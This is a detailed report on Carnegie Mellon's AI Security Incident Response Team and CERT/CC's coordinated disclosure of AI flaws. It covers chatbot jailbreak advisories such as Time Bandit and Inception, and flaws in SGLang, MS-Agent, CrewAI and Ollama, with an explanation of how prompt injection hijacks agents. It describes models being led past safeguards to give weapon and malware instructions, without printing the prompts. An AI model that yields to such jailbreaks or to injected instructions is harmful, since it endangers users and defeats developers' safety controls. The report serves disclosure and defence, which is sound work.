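# The AI Security Incident Response Team at Carnegie Mellon: how it handles reports and what it has done since 2023

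## What AISIRT is and how it handles a report

The AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) is a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) that studies security flaws in artificial intelligence systems and attacks on those systems, and helps the makers fix the flaws. It works alongside an older SEI group, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. AI cases go through a procedure that CERT/CC built for ordinary software. People report flaws to AISIRT using CERT/CC's form, and any public advisory, which may come weeks or months later, carries CERT/CC's name.

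### Who runs it, who pays and why it exists

The *2018 SEI Year in Review* describes the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) as a federally funded research and development center operated by Carnegie Mellon and sponsored by the US Department of Defense. Around the time of AISIRT's launch, Federal News Network interviewed Greg Touhill, director of the SEI's CERT Division. The interview, *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, mentions AISIRT sponsors in the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, but Touhill gave no budget for the team.

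Touhill's case for a separate team began with the reports CERT/CC was already receiving. They described attacks through the data supply chain, attacks on algorithms, hardware and software defects, and scans by outsiders trying to learn how a model was built. All of these reports were under embargo at the time, so nobody outside could check his description against them. Touhill thought most of the problems repeated those from the previous thirty years of computer security. He called some of them self-inflicted because developers had skipped ordinary engineering practice in a race to market.

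He thought the difficulty of diagnosis was new. An AI system may run across several companies' clouds and mix several programming languages, which makes it hard to tell an attack from a defect. Touhill added that when a model keeps learning, investigators can never get back to the moment it went wrong. That point applies less to the many language models whose weights stay fixed between releases, but a company can still replace a hosted model, or the filters around it, before an analyst finishes testing.

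AISIRT was partly operational in August 2023 and fully operational in October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024), which covered a conference talk by Touhill and his colleague Lauren McIlvenny. The Software Engineering Institute announced the team in a press release on 28 November. In *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, Carnegie Mellon University promised to support the security response work that President Biden's executive order on AI had called for. The team already existed when Biden signed that order on 30 October.

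McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, told the conference that the "vulnerabilities" it handles come in three kinds. The first is ordinary software flaws, such as a server that lets a stranger run commands on it. The second is weaknesses in machine learning, such as an image classifier that a few altered pixels can fool. The third is flaws that allow an attack that combines the two, as when an intruder breaks into a server to tamper with a model's training data. The description of the Software Engineering Institute's *Best Practices and Lessons Learned in Standing Up an AISIRT* (2024), a podcast with McIlvenny, lists the same three kinds.

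Accounts differ slightly on whose systems the team covers. Infosecurity Magazine limits the remit to AI systems that defense and national security organisations use or take an interest in. Carnegie Mellon University described a wider remit, from commerce and lifestyle platforms to critical infrastructure, with defense and national security among the most important areas. Touhill said the team takes reports from government, industry and consumers because national security and the national economy have become hard to separate. The team therefore seems to prioritize defense without limiting itself to it. Either description would cover a popular chatbot or an open-source library that a government agency might install.

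McIlvenny and Touhill modelled AISIRT on the computer security incident response team, the standing group many organisations keep to deal with break-ins. Its four components are an incident response element, a set of tools for discovering vulnerabilities, a framework for managing them, and a situational awareness service, which in security work usually means watching for new threats and warning those exposed. McIlvenny expected at least a fifth of this structure to change.

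AISIRT is staffed mostly like a conventional incident response team, with system and database administrators, network engineers and threat intelligence researchers, but it also has machine learning practitioners. The team lead must be able to explain technical matters to the people affected by a problem. Specialists from the university and trusted partners join when a case needs them. Neither the launch announcement nor the magazine's account of the talk includes a headcount.

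### Vulnerabilities and incidents

AISIRT takes reports of both vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that somebody could exploit, and incidents, in which somebody has exploited a weakness or a system has failed and caused harm without an attacker. The university invited people to report "AI attacks or vulnerabilities" through one form. CERT/CC's published advisories, however, cover vulnerabilities. An advisory may mention that attackers are already using a flaw, but it does not reconstruct a break-in or follow a victim's recovery, so someone who reads only the advisories will see little of the team's incident response, even if the team does a lot of it.

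The term "vulnerability" is also hard to apply to AI. The CVE Program, which keeps the worldwide catalogue of vulnerabilities, ties the term to damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that secrets leak, data or behaviour changes without permission, or a service stops working. A jailbreak, which is input that makes a model produce content its developer meant it to refuse, does not fit this definition neatly. A chatbot that gives out dangerous instructions may have leaked no private data and may still be running normally.

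### From report to public note

The procedure is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the product's makers privately, the makers get time to fix it, and then the public learns about it. CERT/CC calls these makers "vendors", a term that includes AI companies and unpaid maintainers of open-source code.

CERT/CC advises finders to approach the vendor themselves first. If that fails, or if they need help with several vendors at once, they can submit CERT/CC's form, and the case goes into VINCE, the web platform CERT/CC has used since May 2020. By submitting the form, the reporter accepts that CERT/CC makes the final decisions about coordination and about what appears on its site, but the reporter still owns the information and may publish it at any time. Reports can also reach VINCE from FLARE-AI, an open-source service for reporting AI flaws. According to the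 MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), FLARE-AI launched as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

CERT/CC usually answers a report within 24 to 48 hours, though a decision can take longer. It turns down many requests, including some good ones, because it lacks the time and staff. It tends to decline when the reporter offers no strong evidence, or wants only an identifier or only publicity for a case that others have already coordinated. It also scores the severity of each report, using a variant of the standard Common Vulnerability Scoring System that accounts for how widely the product is used. It may therefore decline a report of a serious vulnerability in an AI tool that few people use. The finished advisory does not include the score, because CERT/CC stopped publishing severity scores in 2020.

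During triage, CERT/CC also tries to verify the report, which is particularly difficult for AI systems. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* notes that these systems are often opaque even to their developers. A tester can see the inputs and outputs but may see little of what happens in between. CERT/CC gives low priority to reports without a proof of concept or a proposed patch, but a proof of concept against a chatbot can succeed on one try and fail on the next because these models usually choose their words partly at random.

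After accepting a report, CERT/CC contacts the vendor to ask whether the flaw is real, whether a recent or upcoming release addresses it, when a fix might be ready if not, and what more information the vendor needs. Each case in VINCE has a number beginning with VU# and can include several related vulnerabilities. The reporter, vendors and coordinators talk in a shared thread, where vendors who join late can read all earlier messages. Any participant can also message CERT/CC privately.

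The thread matters most when one flaw affects many products, because CERT/CC can then bring in the "downstream" vendors who build somebody else's code into their own. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also lets it give advance notice to anyone it trusts who could help with the solution, including outside experts, infrastructure sites at risk and sponsors. The policy does not name the sponsors, but the Department of Defense would presumably qualify because it sponsors the SEI.

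CERT/CC's analysts compare how new vendors react to the first message with the stages of grief, from denial through bargaining to acceptance. They also find that many new vendors have no process for receiving reports.

CERT/CC normally waits 45 days before publishing a vulnerability, and then publishes even if no patch exists. CERT/CC (2000) introduced this rule on 9 October 2000 for "all vulnerabilities" reported to it. The current text is almost identical, but CERT/CC has dropped the word "all" and now says that it may not publish everything. Under the policy, the 45 days start with the initial report, but in CERT/CC's step-by-step guide they start with the first attempt to contact the vendor. The two dates should be close together, but they could differ by days if that first attempt is delayed.

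CERT/CC argues that a shorter deadline would not help much, because large organisations already struggle to meet the current one. It thinks waiting indefinitely for a fix would be worse, because researchers without a responsible channel often feel driven to publish on their own to pressure the vendor into acting. CERT/CC publishes earlier if a vulnerability is being actively exploited or poses an especially serious threat, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. Vendors and reporters can also negotiate the date. If a vendor never answers, CERT/CC sends a reminder, tries to warn downstream vendors and publishes anyway.

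The policy has no separate timetable for AI. That may be a weakness, because CERT/CC's analysts concede that people in the field disagree about what "fixing" an AI vulnerability means. A developer can patch a faulty server in the usual way, while a model that follows harmful instructions might need retraining, or a filter that blocks the reported wording but not other versions of it. How hard it is to meet the 45-day timetable depends heavily on which fix is needed.

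Before publication, the flaw normally receives a CVE ID, a unique public identifier for that defect. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that more than 530 organisations could issue these IDs by August 2026. Many are vendors that number flaws in their own products, and CERT/CC prefers to let such a vendor assign the ID. It assigns the ID itself if no affected vendor has the authority, if a vendor declines or is unable to act, or if an urgent case involves several vendors and it is unclear which should do it. CERT/CC passes its IDs to the public CVE List even when it publishes nothing else about the case, so a count of its advisories understates the number of flaws it has handled.

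CERT/CC publishes its advisory as a vulnerability note. The vendor and reporter usually see a draft one to two weeks before the agreed publication date and can comment on it. CERT/CC may still decide at this point not to publish. If it goes ahead, the note appears on the agreed date, typically alongside advisories from the vendor and the reporter.

### How to read a note

A note opens with a summary, then describes the defect, what an attacker could gain from it and what users can do. Below that is a list of vendors, which is the part readers most easily misread. CERT/CC lists a vendor because it had reason to think the vendor's products might be affected, and some turn out not to be. The list gives each vendor's status for each vulnerability.

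"Affected" means that at least one of the vendor's products has or once had the flaw. In *For Vendors*, CERT/CC asks companies to choose this status even if they have already fixed the product, no longer support it or have decided not to fix the flaw. An AI company that fixed a flaw within a day of hearing about it should therefore have the same "Affected" status as a company that refused to do anything. Readers have to check the vendor's statement or the advice on solutions to tell the two apart.

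"Not Affected" should mean that the flaw never applied to the vendor's products. CERT/CC generally takes a vendor's word for this unless it has strong evidence to the contrary, so the label often rests on the vendor's assertion rather than a test. The coordinators consider the label hard to justify if the vendor recommends any action to its customers, even just reviewing the impact.

"Unknown" is the default status. The vendor may have ignored CERT/CC's message, or may have replied without CERT/CC having processed the reply. CERT/CC may never have found a security contact to write to. The vendor may still be investigating, or may define its terms differently and prefer to point to its own advisory. Many "Unknown" entries are therefore poor evidence that an industry is refusing to respond, and no evidence that its products are safe. The notification date beside each name helps somewhat, but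 CERT/CC sometimes enters the date the vendor first contacted it, or the earliest date the vendor evidently knew about the problem.

CERT/CC publishes vendors' statements essentially word for word, including those that contradict the note. If it disagrees or has something to add, it attaches an addendum under its own name.

### AISIRT's work or CERT/CC's?

None of these fields records whether AISIRT took part. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, an article about FLARE-AI, gives the clearest account of how CERT/CC and AISIRT divide the work. When a report from FLARE-AI arrives in VINCE, experts from both groups will review it and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the developers and vendors concerned. The article does not separate their tasks any further, and it covers only this route into VINCE. AISIRT's specialists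 probably also look at AI flaws reported through the ordinary form, since the university named that form as the way to reach them, but this inference does not show that they worked on any particular case.

Outsiders often confuse the names Carnegie Mellon, CERT and AISIRT. One online *Reading List* on AI flaw disclosure puts all three under a single heading and expands CERT as "Community Emergency Response Team", which is a different thing. The works listed there include the *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which the SEI first issued in 2017, six years before AISIRT existed. The acknowledgements in a vulnerability note are a better guide to who did what. They name the reporter and the note's main author, but the author's name alone does not show whether AISIRT was involved.

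## Two reports of chatbot jailbreaks in 2025

Between January and April 2025, CERT/CC published two notes on jailbreaks of commercial chatbots, one about OpenAI alone and one about eight rival services. Christopher Cullen wrote both, and neither mentions AISIRT.

### Time Bandit

"Time Bandit" was a jailbreak that got OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o to give instructions for making things like drugs, weapons and malware. David Kuszmar, a freelance AI security researcher, found it in November 2024 and had trouble reporting it. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, which draws on his interview with the news site BleepingComputer, OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, a platform where companies collect reports of flaws. Several US agencies, including the FBI, showed no interest. He approached OpenAI again, together with BleepingComputer, but that also failed.

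OpenAI lists Bugcrowd and an email address as contacts for security reports, so Bugcrowd was a normal place to send Kuszmar. But OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its bug bounty when it opened the programme in April 2023, as SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics* pointed out. OpenAI had probably sent him to a channel that excluded his kind of finding.

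He then reported the jailbreak through VINCE. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024, according to its resulting advisory, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (VU#733789, 2025). CERT/CC's testers also reproduced the jailbreak. Several times in a row, ChatGPT removed their prompt and told them it violated the usage policies, then answered it anyway. Apparently one safeguard recognised the request but did not stop the model from responding. One version of the jailbreak worked even for people who had not logged in.

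CERT/CC published on 30 January 2025, its standard 45 days after notifying OpenAI. It wrote that OpenAI "has mitigated this vulnerability" but did not describe a second round of testing to support this. It also quoted an OpenAI spokesperson, who thanked the finder and said the company was constantly making its models more robust. The spokesperson named no specific change and did not claim that the jailbreak had stopped working.

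The vendor table in the same note lists OpenAI as "Unknown", with no statement received, so anyone who read only the table would think OpenAI had never answered. The spokesperson's words probably reached CERT/CC outside the VINCE form for vendor statements.

BleepingComputer could still use the jailbreak on the morning of publication, according to SC Media. heise online reports that, with a few small adjustments, it still worked after OpenAI's reply. CERT/CC revised the note on 27 July 2026, about two weeks after IEEE Spectrum ran Kuszmar's account of his work, but did not change the sentence about mitigation. In that account, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, Kuszmar (2026) treats his findings as evidence of an industry-wide problem and calls for slower deployment and more transparency.

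### Two jailbreaks that worked across rival services

CERT/CC published the second note, VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), on 25 April. Kuszmar had reported one jailbreak, called "Inception", and Jacob Liddle the other. Each needed little rewording to get past the safeguards of chatbots from competing companies. CERT/CC named eight services as affected by Inception: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. It named all but Meta AI as affected by Liddle's jailbreak.

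The vendor table has only seven entries:

| Vendor | Notified (2025) | Days before publication | Status | Statement in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Not Affected (Inception); Unknown (Liddle's jailbreak) | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Google | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | None |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | None |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | None |
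| Meta | 18 March | 38 | Unknown | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | Unknown | None |

Microsoft, which makes Copilot, is missing. CERT/CC gave no reason, so it is unclear whether anyone warned Microsoft before publication. X got about a third as much notice as most of the other companies. Such differences are hard to avoid with a single publication date, because waiting for the last company would have delayed publication of the jailbreaks for all the others.

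CERT/CC also wrote that "various affected vendors" had given statements and altered their services. The table contains one statement, from DeepSeek, which promised only to keep improving its model's protection. Other companies may have replied by email or telephone. Without names or dates, though, users of a given chatbot could not tell whether its developer had done anything.

The machine-readable version has even less information about the vendors' positions. Its format allows only two statuses, affected and not affected, so CERT/CC could not carry over the "Unknown" entries. DeepSeek is the only vendor left in the structured data, and it is marked as not affected, so software that reads only this data would find no affected products.

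### What the coordinator added

In the Time Bandit case, CERT/CC got an answer from OpenAI after Kuszmar had failed to get one. It also independently confirmed that his method worked and set a date for making the problem public, regardless of what OpenAI did.

In April, CERT/CC combined two people's findings into one case and notified five competing companies on the same day. Without that coordination, a researcher with a jailbreak that works on eight services would have to find a contact at each company and follow eight sets of rules, and each company could reasonably assume the problem was specific to its own model. Carnegie Mellon University has since presented this kind of cross-platform disclosure as a benefit of connecting FLARE-AI to VINCE.

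However, CERT/CC could not make the vendors explain themselves. Seven weeks after the first notifications, the table had no statement from six of the seven vendors it listed.

### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

The example DeepSeek received apparently contained what looked like internal parameters and a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. DeepSeek replied that the model had made these up, so nothing had leaked. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they would need to compare the output with the real instructions. DeepSeek also argued that the rest was "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture.

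The second point is well supported. Jailbreaks fit the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability poorly, and there may be no particular defect to repair. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". If so, every chatbot is permanently "affected", and the label doesn't help users decide which one to trust. OpenAI (2026) took a similar position when it launched a bounty for safety problems. It left jailbreaks out of the programme's general scope, and specifically excluded those that only produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. For findings outside its listed categories, it asked for a direct path to user harm and "discrete remediation steps".

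The argument for CERT/CC's approach is that developers install safeguards to stop certain uses of their products, so a method that reliably gets past them defeats a security control. CERT/CC treats other security controls the same way. Twelve days after the April note, according to its *Vulnerability Notes Database*, it published one on a Radware web application firewall, which screens traffic to websites, because attackers could bypass the firewall's filter. CERT/CC conceded that the April jailbreaks were "of low severity on their own", but it was worried that they worked across so many services, which pointed to a weakness the developers shared.

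Getting past a chatbot's safeguards is only partly like getting past a firewall, because it yields an answer rather than access to a particular customer's server. How much that matters depends on whether the answer lets someone do something they could not have done with a search engine or a less restricted model. The disagreement is therefore partly about definitions and partly about how much help the models give, which changes as they improve.

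Developers treat some jailbreaks as serious flaws. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats its whole biosafety challenge. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both for all users, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

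Even then, people disagreed about whether the finding was a jailbreak. Anthropic's tests showed that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, reviewed the report and thought the model had done ordinary defensive work as intended. The programmer Simon Willison collected her comments in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* and agreed with her. So a coordinator may have to settle what a safeguard was supposed to block before deciding whether anyone got past it.

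One option is to handle these problems without deciding whether they are vulnerabilities. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a separate disclosure process for AI flaws, arguing that the existing process for software security did not suit them. On a smaller scale, OpenAI's safety bounty similarly accepts reports of certain harmful behaviours that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities.

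DeepSeek's objection is a reasonable argument about the word, but it does not justify the "Not Affected" label. DeepSeek had accepted that this could bypass its restrictions, and CERT/CC's own text lists DeepSeek among the affected services.

A common measure of severity would help more than agreement on the word. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to develop one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft has four criteria:

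- how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools
- how many distinct offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone can obtain the technique

None of them measures how many companies' models the same jailbreak works on, which was CERT/CC's main reason for concern in April 2025. A coordinator using this scale would need to add that measure.

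### Checking a fix when the model can change

Neither note lists a CVE ID, and the severity fields in CERT/CC's database record for the April note are also empty. CERT/CC did not explain the missing IDs. Flaws involving language models can receive CVE IDs. In October 2026 GitLab, which makes software for managing code, published one for a flaw in how its product handled text passed to a language model. According to the entry in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, customers should upgrade to version 19.2.8, 19.3.5, 19.4.2 or later. An administrator can therefore check whether the installed version includes the fix.

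Somebody using a hosted chatbot usually has no equivalent check. The developer can change the service without telling users or changing the name on the screen. If a jailbreak stops working, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the model, its hidden instructions or a filter changed. The developer might also accidentally undo the improvement in a later update. A test result therefore needs a date, and it is weak evidence of how the service behaves a month later.

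Chance makes it harder to tell whether a jailbreak has been fixed. If a change cuts the jailbreak's success rate to 5% and each attempt is independent, a tester who tries ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes and wrongly concluding that the problem is gone. CERT/CC reported in January that it had reproduced Time Bandit "several times in a row" but gave no success rate, so later tests have no baseline. The reports about Time Bandit may be compatible, because OpenAI could have made the jailbreak less reliable, which would count as mitigation, while BleepingComputer could still get it to work.

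Developers have begun to describe these problems in rates. For reports of attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time. This threshold is convenient for sorting reports, but an attack that worked one time in five could still do a lot of damage if someone tried it on thousands of people.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change. The classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, a drawback that readers would not have learned about if Anthropic had only called the problem "fixed". This is much better evidence than either 2025 note contains,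 but the 99% figure applies to one specific technique and may not hold for reworded versions of it.

For a note like the April one, CERT/CC could ask each developer for permission to run an agreed set of prompts, with variations, before and after the change. It could then publish the dates and success rates without the prompts. It would still need to repeat the test from time to time.

### Later notes

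CERT/CC seems to have rarely published notes about jailbreaks. Its listings for May to early December 2025, 16 December to 20 January, 7 August to 16 September 2026 and 25 September to 26 October 2026 contain no other title about one. The closest is a note of 24 November 2025 about Retell AI, which sells automated voice agents. Kriplani (2025) warned in *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* that weak safeguards let attackers use the agents to make many fraudulent calls.

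That complaint was about how a company had built its product. The remedies were more concrete: restricting what the agents may do and requiring human approval for risky or high-volume tasks. The response was no better, as none of the five voice-agent companies that CERT/CC notified has a statement in the note. CERT/CC notified Retell AI 87 days before publication and the other four about two months before.

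Researchers may also be reporting jailbreaks directly to developers, who now run more programmes for this, with widely varying terms. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* contrasts two run by Anthropic. Its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is closed, while anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and may publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic. AI Frontiers attributes the difference more to outside pressure after the export controls than to the severity of the risks.

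## Flaws in the software that runs AI models and agents, 2026

In 2026 CERT/CC published notes on several programs that people install themselves. Users of such programs can check for a fix more easily than users of a hosted chatbot can. SGLang and Ollama load AI models and answer requests to them. MS-Agent and CrewAI let a model act as an agent, carrying out tasks by running commands, opening files or calling other programs. The notes do not name AISIRT, and CERT/CC published all of them before it knew of a complete fix.

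### Five notes on SGLang

SGLang is an open-source program that serves language models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, often from several machines at once. CERT/CC's five notes on SGLang describe 14 flaws.

| Note | Published (2026) | Reporter | Flaws | CVE IDs | Maintainers' response before publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VU#665416 | 12 March | Igor Stepansky | 3 | CVE-2026-3059, CVE-2026-3060, CVE-2026-3989 | None |
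| VU#915947 | 20 April | Stuart Beck | 1 | CVE-2026-5760 | None |
| VU#777338 | 18 May | Alon Shakevsky | 3 | CVE-2026-7301, CVE-2026-7302, CVE-2026-7304 | None |
| VU#326070 | 16 July | Email address only | 1 | CVE-2026-14890 | None, though they had begun replacing the unsafe data format |
| VU#281278 | 30 July | Apoorv Dayal | 6 | CVE-2026-15969, -15971, -15974, -15976, -15977 and -15978 | CERT/CC called its attempts "unsuccessful"; the replacement work continued |

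Ten of the 14 could let an attacker run code on the server. The other four could let an attacker write files to the server, read its local files, obtain its keys or copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Many of the flaws are exposed only with certain settings. Orca Security, where Stepansky works, pointed out that a default SGLang server handling only text does not expose the two network flaws he reported. But people often change the defaults because the documentation recommends it. According to Antiproof, which found the three flaws in the May note, one of them depends on an option that is off by default but recommended in SGLang's documentation for two popular models.

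Antiproof and CERT/CC also disagree about the default network setting involved in another of these flaws. According to CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), the affected component accepts connections from any network by default. Antiproof found that the code limits it to the local machine, but that every serving example in the official installation guide overrides this limit, so anyone who followed the guide had an exposed server.

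### How loading data can run code

Eight of the 14 flaws involve unsafe deserialization. To send an object to another program, a program turns it into a string of bytes, which the receiver deserializes to rebuild the object. JSON and some other formats hold only data, such as text, numbers and lists. Python's pickle format also holds instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can call other functions on the receiving machine. The receiver follows the instructions as it reads them, before it can check what they do, so a server that deserializes pickled data from strangers lets them run code on it.

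Python's documentation warns against this, but pickle is convenient for AI software. SGLang can divide a large job among several programs, sometimes on different machines, and these programs constantly exchange Python objects. Many of the objects contain tensors, the arrays of numbers that models compute with. Pickle can handle nearly all of these objects without anyone designing a message format. CERT/CC recommends safer formats, including msgpack, but msgpack does not support tensors directly, so switching to it takes work in each part of the program.

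Developers may also assume that only their own machines can reach these connections. One SGLang maintainer argued that the flaws were less severe than their CVE entries suggested, because people usually run such services on a private or guarded network. That is a fair point about well-run data centres, but users who have exposed the service by mistake remain vulnerable, and an attacker who gets into any other machine on the private network can still exploit the flaws.

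Orca Security counted more than 20 places where SGLang loaded data unsafely, and noted a similar flaw in vLLM, another program for serving models. This helps explain why the notes continued to appear, since each new reporter could find the same mistake in a different part of the code.

### From private report to publication

Stepansky found the first flaws on 4 February and reported them that day to both SGLang and CERT/CC, according to Orca Security's timeline. CERT/CC opened a case on 9 February, invited the maintainers to join, and set publication for 26 March, 45 days later. It emailed the maintainers on 17 February. After hearing nothing, it planned to ask for help from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which sponsors the notes.

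Christopher Cullen of CERT/CC found the third flaw described in the March note, which was in a script for replaying crash records. He also wrote a patch for the network code that limited connections to the local machine, which Orca thought would be enough to stop remote attacks. The patch introduced msgpack, but the program would still fall back to pickle for messages it could not otherwise read. Cullen offered the patch to the maintainers through GitHub in early March and again got no answer.

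CERT/CC published on 12 March, two weeks ahead of schedule, without explaining the change. Orca had published an article the day before, so there was little left to keep secret. Antiproof had independently reported one of the flaws to SGLang's maintainers on 10 March.

The maintainers were still working on the project. Snyk, a security company that rates open-source packages, found about 450 contributors and a release within the previous ten days. It also counted 650 open issues and 2,659 open pull requests (proposed code changes), so the maintainers may have missed the reports. They also hadn't responded to the people who reported at least two other flaws, according to releasealert.dev's *CVE History*, so the problem was not specific to CERT/CC.

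Publication did get the project's attention, and a week later zwang86 (2026) proposed a repair in *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989*. The proposal kept pickle but added a filter, SafeUnpickler, to block dangerous functions. Reviewers debated how well this would work. One maintainer warned that attackers could get around the filter however carefully the project wrote its lists, and that extending them would become "a game of cat and mouse". The contributors agreed to use the filter only for the crash-record script and to repair the network code separately. They merged the change on 27 March.

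Cullen then joined the discussion and asked whether someone could represent SGLang in VINCE before future flaws became public. Nobody seems to have taken on that role, since CERT/CC was still reporting failed coordination on 30 July. One of the six flaws it published that day was a bypass of SafeUnpickler, as the maintainer had predicted in March.

The maintainers do seem to work with some outsiders. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) describes how the company worked with SGLang to fix a bug that exposed cached data from one request to another. Perhaps a large user has better contacts in the project than a coordinator writing to it for the first time.

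### Which SGLang flaws have fixes

Four of the 14 flaws have a fix in an identifiable release. On 7 April, CERT/CC revised its March note to say that version 0.5.10 addresses all three flaws. The linked pull request repairs only the crash-record script, so other changes must have repaired the network code. releasealert.dev also lists 0.5.10 as the first unaffected version, though it may have taken this from CERT/CC.

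The fourth is the flaw in the April note, which an attacker could trigger through a malicious model file. *CVE-2026-5760*, an AI-generated summary from the security company Wiz, lists version 0.5.11 as containing the fix, which the project merged on 29 April. CERT/CC had last revised its note two days earlier, and its October listing shows no later revision. Someone who relied on the note would still believe that no patch existed, when they only needed to upgrade. This failure seems avoidable, because CERT/CC could check a project's releases even if its maintainers never reply.

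It is less clear whether the other ten have been fixed. For the three May flaws, releasealert.dev lists versions up to 0.5.12 as affected. That could mean the next version fixed them, or only that 0.5.12 was the newest version when someone compiled the entry. For the 16 July flaw, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) says the maintainers had begun moving to msgpack but had left pickle on by default. CERT/CC had not revised that note by late August. Around the same time, Wiz listed five of the six 30 July flaws as having no fix and did not list the sixth.

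SGLang had reached version 0.5.22 by October, so later releases may have fixed some of these flaws without anyone updating the advisories. However, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) describes a separate critical flaw in every version from 0.5.10, which fixed the March flaws, to 0.5.22.

### MS-Agent and prompt injection

An attacker may be able to exploit MS-Agent, ModelScope's framework for building AI agents, just by writing something that the agent will read, whereas attacking SGLang over the network requires a connection to the server.

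This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a document that contains an instruction to do something else. The model receives both the request and the document as text, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from the document's. If it follows the instruction in the document, the attacker can use whatever powers the user gave the agent.

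MS-Agent can let a model run operating system commands through a shell. According to CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026), the framework checks each command against a list of forbidden patterns, but an attacker can phrase a command to get past the list. SGLang's SafeUnpickler had much the same weakness. Such lists tend to fail because the defender has to anticipate every dangerous variant. CERT/CC instead recommended a list of permitted commands, a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the damage), and as few privileges as possible.

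CERT/CC notified ModelScope on 15 January 2026 and published on 2 March, 46 days later, without a patch or a statement from the company.

### CrewAI replied, but Ollama did not

CrewAI, which makes software for coordinating agents, did respond. CERT/CC notified it on 5 January about four flaws that Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata had reported. An attacker could use prompt injection to exploit them together. One of CrewAI's tools ran code inside Docker, which isolates the code from the rest of the machine, but switched to a weaker sandbox if Docker was unavailable.

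According to CERT/CC's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), early comments from the company behind CrewAI covered only two of the flaws. The company acknowledged an oversight in the weaker sandbox but said it had documented the switch to that sandbox. It promised to block some of the risky modules and said it was considering an option to stop the tool from running without Docker. CERT/CC published the note on 30 March, 84 days after notifying the company.

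By 20 May CrewAI had removed the tool altogether and added checks on file paths and web addresses, which users can switch off. It reported that current releases fixed all four flaws. CERT/CC added this statement to the vendor section of the note but left the summary and advice above it unchanged, including the sentence that no complete patch was available. The vendor section still lists CrewAI as "Affected" despite the fixes, as CERT/CC's rules require.

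Jeremy Brown used AI to help find a flaw in how Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, compresses models. Ollama did not check the size stated in a model file, so a false size could make it copy unrelated data from the server's memory into a new model. CERT/CC tried to notify Ollama on 9 February. It published *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) 72 days later, saying it had been unable to reach the vendor and had no patch to offer.

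The security company Cyera disclosed a very similar Ollama flaw soon afterwards. According to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026), Cyera's flaw probably affected more than 300,000 servers and was present in versions before 0.17.1. The two flaws have different CVE IDs, so upgrading to 0.17.1 does not necessarily fix the one Brown found.

### What is new about AI here

Most of these flaws are ordinary software security problems. Programmers have known for decades not to trust the size listed in a file, and not to let an uploaded file determine where the server saves it. The usual fixes, such as replacing pickle or checking an address, also work and don't require retraining a model. These cases support Touhill's view that most AI security problems repeat old ones.

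Model files can contain parts that a program executes, though people who download them from public sites may think of them as just large collections of numbers. The SGLang flaw in the April note was in the chat template, a piece of the model file that sets out how to arrange a conversation before the model reads it. SGLang ran the template without restricting what it could do. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that llama_cpp_python, another package for running models, had earlier had the same kind of flaw, and that vLLM had blocked a similar route of attack in late 2025. The type of file is new, but the remedy is familiar from Office documents with malicious macros, which caused much the same trouble.

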